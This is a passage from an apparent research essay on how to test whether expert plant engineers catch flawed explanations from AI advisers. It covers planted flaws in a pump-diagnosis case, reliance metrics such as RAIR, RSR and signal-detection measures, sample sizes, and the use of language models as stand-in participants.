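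Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase "decision utility", but they measured opinions rather than decisions. Most participants in the severe-weather testbed also rated the explanations at least somewhat useful, although many hardly used them.

*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024), a PhD thesis from the University of Edinburgh, includes a study of how scientists at a research centre used AI software. Over four days there, Simkute observed and interviewed five scientists, and also interviewed four developers and their team leader. The scientists had not thought about explainability before Simkute asked about it. One preferred to check a few of the software's results by eye. If several looked wrong, this scientist would check more, change the settings or do the analysis by hand.

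The same scientist expected to trust the software more if it were easier to understand, and was more likely to check results by hand when it wasn't. A better explanation could therefore lead to fewer checks. One of the US forecasters said that knowing how the guidance combined its inputs would mean not having to check the other parameters. Another wanted the same information to look for a mistake, because the guidance had put a supercell in an unexpected place. In the nurse-scheduling experiment, explanations may also have replaced some checking.

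### Switching off what nobody can explain

Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, explained why plants abandon AI advisers in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026). When something happens that nobody can explain, he said, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running.

This evidence is about adoption. It doesn't show that unexplained advice is more often wrong or that explained advice is safe to follow. An operator who ignores all unexplained advice will lose good advice along with bad. Ashcraft also warned against changing a plant's settings without finding out why it is underperforming, because a restricted heat exchanger, a plugging instrument and a change in the feed have different consequences downstream.

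Dow's trial of an AI adviser called AVA, on a couple of its control applications, suggests that explanation is only part of the problem. Dow's specialists felt that AVA added little to what they could already see on existing displays, and the company has not given it to operators because it costs too much for what it delivers. Ashcraft thinks such tools would help newer engineers most, but those engineers are also the least likely to notice when the adviser is wrong.

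Experienced operators may also reject advice because they disagree with it. A designer's portfolio page, *Explainable AI for the Process Industry*, describes a system that recommended how to use chemicals for bleaching pulp. Few operators used it, because they found its advice hard to trust when it differed from what they would have done. An explanation might persuade them to use the system more, but that would be an improvement only if the system was right when they disagreed.

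Some software goes unused simply because people can't open it. Three of the five scientists in Simkute's study couldn't open the program they were supposed to demonstrate. The developers had assumed that using a command line was basic knowledge, and one took the lack of complaints to mean that people were managing. A plant with the same problem could spend months improving explanations that nobody sees.

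### What interviews can establish

Interviews are a good way to find the words and quantities an explanation should use. All eight copper operators had trouble finding the information they wanted during the covered-forecast test, and follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally rely on. The copper plant's model also used inputs that meant nothing to the operators, such as the day of the month. A developer who tested only the model could easily miss both problems. Co-design can catch them earlier. In *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators* (2025), operators of the Kraft pulp-making process took part in every step of designing ways to give feedback to an AI system.

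But these studies didn't measure how often people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. An operator can truthfully call an explanation clear, relevant and in the right vocabulary, and still accept a false one. People also can't reliably predict what they will do during a busy shift. One US forecaster raised a trust rating from 2 to 8 after reading about the hail prototype, but still wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further.

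Interviews also depend on what people think to ask for. An engineer who has always traced a warm outlet to deposits may ask for the exchanger's cleaning history and a chart of fouling over time, but not for the heat balance that would expose a faulty thermometer.

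## How to design a test of expert validation

A test of whether engineers would catch an error like that faulty thermometer needs advice with the kinds of errors a real system might make. It must also distinguish engineers who found the error from those who were merely wary of the software.

### Cases with known answers

The researchers need cases in which they know what was wrong with the machine. They can choose the fault in a simulator, so nobody can dispute the answer, and they can include faults too rare to appear in a plant's records. Simulated readings tend to be too clean, so they should add noise and an occasional drifting instrument.

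The other source is closed fault records, in which a crew that opened the equipment wrote down what they found. The readings are as untidy as those in any plant. But crews mostly open equipment that somebody already suspects is faulty, so the records rarely include a fault that nobody noticed. Engineers may also remember a case from their own plant, so the records should come from a different one.

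Suppose one case involves a pump that normally delivers 100 cubic metres of water an hour. Water enters at 2.0 bar and leaves at 6.0, so the pump adds 4.0 bar. Then the strainer in front of the pump partly blocks. The flow drops to 90, the inlet pressure to 1.1 bar and the outlet pressure to 5.2. The pump now adds 4.1 bar, slightly more than before, as a healthy pump of this kind does at lower flow. The right recommendation is to clean the strainer.

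### Planting the flaws

Small changes to the pump case produce five kinds of planted flaw.

| Planted flaw | What the software reports | How an engineer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice with a coherent story | Replace the impeller. It has worn and adds less pressure, so the flow and outlet pressure have fallen. | The inlet pressure has fallen too, so the pump still adds 4.1 bar |
| Right advice with the wrong mechanism | Clean the strainer. The blockage is slowing the motor. | The motor speed has not changed |
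| A broken balance | Clean the strainer. The flow has fallen to 90. | The two pipes that the pump feeds still carry 100 between them |
| Use outside valid conditions | Replace the impeller. The pump adds only 3.2 bar. | An operator has turned the pump down to 90 per cent speed, where 3.2 is normal |
| A stated reason the model did not use | Clean the strainer. The inlet pressure has fallen. | Changing the inlet pressure does not change the recommendation, because the model only counts days since the last cleaning |

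The coherent story is probably the most dangerous of these. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research suggesting that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Experts may also miss a wrong mechanism when the advice is right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice, cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

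An explanation may cite a reason the model did not use. An engineer can't detect this flaw from the readings, because the inlet pressure really has fallen and the strainer really is blocked, so she makes no mistake by accepting the advice. She can find the flaw only if the test lets her change an input and run the model again. Researchers should score this flaw separately, or they will blame engineers for missing something they could not see.

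Each flawed explanation needs a sound counterpart of the same length and style. Otherwise engineers may learn to identify the flawed explanations by their clumsy wording. One way to check is to give a language model the explanations without any plant readings and ask which are flawed. If it does much better than chance on flaws that should be detectable only from the readings, the wording reveals which explanations are flawed.

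An engineer might also paste the whole case into another AI system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's AI floor as the success rate of the best such shortcut, and recommends measuring it before anyone takes the test. If a shortcut fails in all of 29 trial runs, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it works less than 10 per cent of the time. For a person who finds a question moderately hard, a floor of 50 per cent cuts the information it supplies to a third of what it would supply with a floor of zero, so a test needs three times as many such questions. In about 700 simulated runs, Peh and colleagues found that a current model working alone could succeed despite many of the usual ways of making a task hard. Unsupervised testing at home is therefore risky.

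### Five displays to compare

The test has five arms, or conditions, each with a different display for the engineers. Every arm includes the plant's usual screen, because nobody could diagnose a pump without it.

| Arm | What it adds to the usual screen | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | – |
| Recommendation only | The proposed action | The effect of advice |
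| Prose rationale | The action and a fluent paragraph | The effect of a plausible justification |
| Domain-grounded explanation | The action, with quantities, a mechanism and rival causes | The effect of reasons that engineers can check |
| The same with raw data | The readings behind each claim | The effect of having the evidence at hand |

The prose and the domain-grounded explanation should justify the same diagnosis and contain the same planted flaw. The flaw will often be harder to see in the prose, and the comparison should capture that difference. For example, if the flaw is a balance that doesn't add up, an expert could spot it from "flow has fallen from 100 to 90" but not from "flow has fallen markedly".

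If the last arm does best, the readings alone might have produced the gain. If there are enough engineers, a sixth arm with the recommendation and the raw readings but no explanation would show whether they did. There is some evidence that people use raw data and explanations differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

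Each case should appear in every arm, for different engineers, so that no display gets the easy cases.

### What the engineers do

In the arms with AI, the engineer first records her own decision, although this may affect how she treats the advice. She then sees the recommendation and decides again. Finally, she says whether every stated reason is right and, if not, which one is wrong.

The second question matters because a vote can be right by luck. An engineer who rejects the impeller replacement because she distrusts all software gets the same credit for her vote as one who noticed the inlet pressure. Only the second engineer can point to the false statement. If an explanation contains six statements, someone who guesses will pick the false one a sixth of the time. Peh and colleagues' formula for the AI floor can correct for this. If $k$ is the share of flaws that engineers really find,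 and they guess at the rest, then

$$\text{share marked correctly} = k + \frac{1-k}{6}.$$

Engineers who mark half of the flaws correctly have therefore really found about 40 per cent of them.

Another check comes from Peh and colleagues, who switch off the AI after a candidate submits a piece of work and then ask the candidate questions about the work. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test. In the pump test, the researchers could hide the explanation after the vote and ask the experts which reading decided their vote.

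They should also record how confident the engineer is, how long she takes and which readings she opens. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score, because someone who passes on an AI's output without reading it will always be the fastest.

### Relative reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures that compare a person's decisions before and after the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right:

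$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which she switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases in which she was wrong and the advice was right}}.$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which she was right and the advice was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which she kept her right answer}}{\text{cases in which she was right and the advice was wrong}}.$$

Both measures leave out cases in which the advice agreed with her first answer. A score of 1 on both would be perfect.

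Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a borderline significant increase (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them much more likely to follow bad advice.

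Other explanations have raised one measure and lowered the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher RAIR than feature attributions, but lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only the RAIR result would make the examples look like a clear success.

RAIR is awkward to use with experts because their initial answers are seldom wrong. Suppose an engineer diagnoses 80 per cent of cases correctly without help. Of 20 cases where the AI's advice is right, only about four would count towards her RAIR, so a single decision could change it by 25 percentage points. Researchers can pool the cases from all the engineers in an arm before calculating the ratio, but the cases that count are still the ones the engineers found hardest.

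### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures discrimination separately from a general readiness to accept advice. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that engineers accept and $F$ the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

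The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28. The first measure, $d'$, is called discrimination and is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, $c$, is called the criterion and is negative for someone inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it.

If an engineer accepts all 20 correct recommendations, $z(1)$ is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a common correction that adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

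Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these measures to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People who disagreed with right advice switched to it only 34 per cent of the time, and those who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own right answer 80 per cent of the time. They were too reluctant to take advice and poor at telling when to take it. In the datasets that included explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of improved discrimination between right and wrong advice.

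### Where the losses come from

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides a person's lost accuracy into two parts. Suppose an engineer disagrees with the software on ten yes-or-no cases. The software is right about six and she is right about the other four. Someone who used the readings perfectly would get all ten right.

She switches to the software's answer eight times. Even if she chose the best eight cases, two of those switches would be mistakes, because the software is right only six times. So she loses two cases by following the software too often. Only five of her switches are actually to right answers, so she gets six cases right in total. She loses the other two by switching in the wrong cases.

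Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and the two need different remedies. Telling the engineer how often the software is right might stop her from switching too often, but it wouldn't help her choose the right cases to switch on. When they reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school admission questions, they found that participants relied on the AI slightly too much, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

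### An ideal decision-maker

Researchers also need to know how well anyone could do. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each pattern of readings goes with each fault and always takes the best action. They define three values:

- The **theoretic value** is how much better the ideal decision-maker does with the readings than without them. If it is small, no explanation can help much.
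- The **human-complementary value** is how much better the ideal decision-maker does with the readings than with only the engineers' unaided verdicts. If it is small, the engineers already extract nearly everything useful.
- The **behavioural value** is how much better real engineers do with the explanation than without it.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about this research, Jessica Hullman advises checking the first two before running an experiment to measure the third. That requires a pilot in which people work without explanations. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of a task about the tone of product reviews, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could judge without them, so researchers could have used a pilot to predict that the explanations would fail.

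The calculation needs many cases. With only 40, the ideal decision-maker could match each set of readings to its answer and appear perfect. A simulator has an advantage over fault records because it can generate thousands of extra cases.

### An invented result

This example uses invented numbers, which are averages over many engineers. Each engineer judges 20 sound recommendations and 20 wrong ones.

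| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Right decisions in the test | 30 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| $d'$ | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| $c$ | −0.51 | −0.95 |

With explanations, the engineers are somewhat worse at telling right advice from wrong and much more willing to accept advice of either kind. Most of the harm comes from the greater willingness to accept advice. If their ability to tell right from wrong ($d'$) had stayed at 1.53 while the number of right recommendations they accepted rose to 19, they would still have accepted about 11 wrong ones.

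In the plant, however, 90 per cent of the software's advice is right. If engineers behave there as they did in the test, their accuracy without and with explanations will be

$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 87\%, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 89.5\%.$$

Out of every 1,000 recommendations, engineers with explanations would reject 45 right ones instead of 90, but accept 60 wrong ones instead of 40. Accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points, which a vendor could truthfully advertise. But the explanations would lose the plant money if accepting a wrong recommendation costs more than 2.25 times as much as rejecting a right one. They would also lower accuracy if the share of right recommendations fell below 80 per cent, perhaps after a change of equipment.

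Accuracy also favours engineers who don't check anything. Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 90 per cent of the time, which beats both groups. The best criterion depends on costs as well as on how often the advice is right:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{\text{share wrong} \times \text{cost of accepting wrong advice}}{\text{share right} \times \text{cost of rejecting right advice}}\right).$$

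If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, engineers with a $d'$ of 1.53 should accept about 99 per cent of right advice and 75 per cent of wrong advice, and would be right 91 per cent of the time. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as bad, they should accept 78 per cent of right advice and 22 per cent of wrong advice. A plant therefore has to estimate how bad each error is before it can decide whether its engineers are too trusting.

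Suppose the ideal decision-maker would get 38 of the 40 test cases right. The engineers without explanations got 30 right, so explanations could have added up to eight correct answers. Instead, the engineers with explanations got three fewer right.

Berger and colleagues' proposed method shows the same pattern in real data. One person and the AI judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and more accurate than giving them advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. The no-AI arm of the pump test would supply the independent judgements needed to try this method without recruiting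 anyone else, and the results should show its accuracy separately for cases the AI got wrong.

### How many engineers

Twenty judgements by one engineer tell researchers less than one judgement each by twenty engineers, because a trusting person will tend to accept wrong advice every time. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect. If each engineer judges $m$ wrong recommendations and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is $\rho$, then

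$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If each engineer judges 20 wrong recommendations, and the correlation between judgements by the same engineer is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The researchers then need 580 judgements, from 29 engineers, to get the equivalent of 200 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption, which the researchers should check in a pilot.

A test with two hundred effective judgements in each of two arms would easily detect a rise in the acceptance of wrong advice from 40 to 60 per cent, but would detect a rise from 40 to 50 per cent only about half the time.

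Giving each engineer more cases soon stops helping. Even if each one judged 40 wrong recommendations, the researchers would still need 25 engineers, and no number of cases would bring the total below 20. If all 29 engineers judge the same 20 flaws, however, the result may depend on those particular flaws. Peh and colleagues point out that a person's score in tests of practical work depends heavily on which tasks they get. It would be better to write 100 flawed cases and give each engineer a different selection.

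Five separate groups of 29 would require 145 engineers. The experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, but most were novices. A company with 30 engineers could compare only two arms, presumably the prose rationale and the domain-grounded explanation. Each engineer would judge 20 cases in each arm, ten of them wrong. That gives about 158 effective judgements per arm. Because the same engineers work in both arms, differences between cautious and trusting engineers largely cancel out. At five minutes a case, the test would take each engineer more than three hours.

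### Planted flaws and real ones

Engineers might catch planted flaws more easily than real mistakes, because software tends to fail on cases that are also difficult for people, while a researcher can plant a flaw in an easy case. Berger and colleagues' data support this concern. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, a second person who hadn't seen its answer sided against it only 47 per cent of the time.

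The researchers can collect real mistakes by running the software on closed fault records. Schemmer and colleagues did something similar with an AI that was right about 86 per cent of reviews, selecting the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time would need about 400 closed cases to produce 20 mistakes, and a large company might have that many. If engineers catch 60 per cent of planted flaws and 30 per cent of real ones, the plant should use the 30 per cent figure. Planted flaws would still help show which kinds of error engineers miss.

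Acceptance may also depend on familiarity with the answer, which researchers could measure by replaying an engineer's own earlier diagnosis as the software's advice.

### Suspicion

When half of the recommendations are wrong, engineers will soon notice and start to doubt all of them. In a plant where one in ten is wrong, they would probably accept more. The projections of 87 and 89.5 per cent assume that engineers behave the same way in both settings, and that may not be true. The criterion is likely to change more than $d'$, which is another reason to report the two separately.

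A test with a realistic share of wrong recommendations would need 200 cases per engineer to include 20 wrong ones. A shorter check would give 29 other engineers 20 cases each, with only two wrong in each set. This would measure how often they accept wrong advice to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a large change. Planting wrong advice among live recommendations would be more realistic still, but somebody might act on it.

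### Language models in place of engineers

Because so few engineers are available, researchers may be tempted to use language models as participants. In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-14B in place of people to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 language models as substitutes for human participants. They adapted five earlier studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. In the study of reliance, people had classified cases best with similar examples, next best without AI, and worst with feature attributions. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with this order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

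That is encouraging, but a ranking of three conditions is easy to match by luck, and for six of the 14 models the range of uncertainty extended below zero. The people in the original study were also not experts. Kenny and colleagues could not use a second reliance task as a main test because the models did so well without help that explanations had little left to improve. The same could happen with the pump, because a model that always subtracts the inlet pressure from the outlet pressure would never fall for the worn impeller, while a busy engineer might.

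Kenny and colleagues also explain why a model can get the order right and the amounts wrong. Suppose engineers accept 40 per cent of wrong advice with one display and 60 per cent with another, while a model accepts 10 and 15 per cent. The model's figures put the displays in the right order, but a plant that relied on them would greatly underestimate how often engineers accept wrong advice. If the model's bias differs between the two displays by more than the real gap of 20 points, the order may be reversed.

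Kenny and colleagues intend the method to complement tests with people, not replace them. Models could help choose which two displays to show to 30 engineers, or find an ambiguous sentence before the engineers see it. To check whether a model can stand in for engineers, researchers could give it the cases that the first ten engineers judged and see whether it misses the same flaws.
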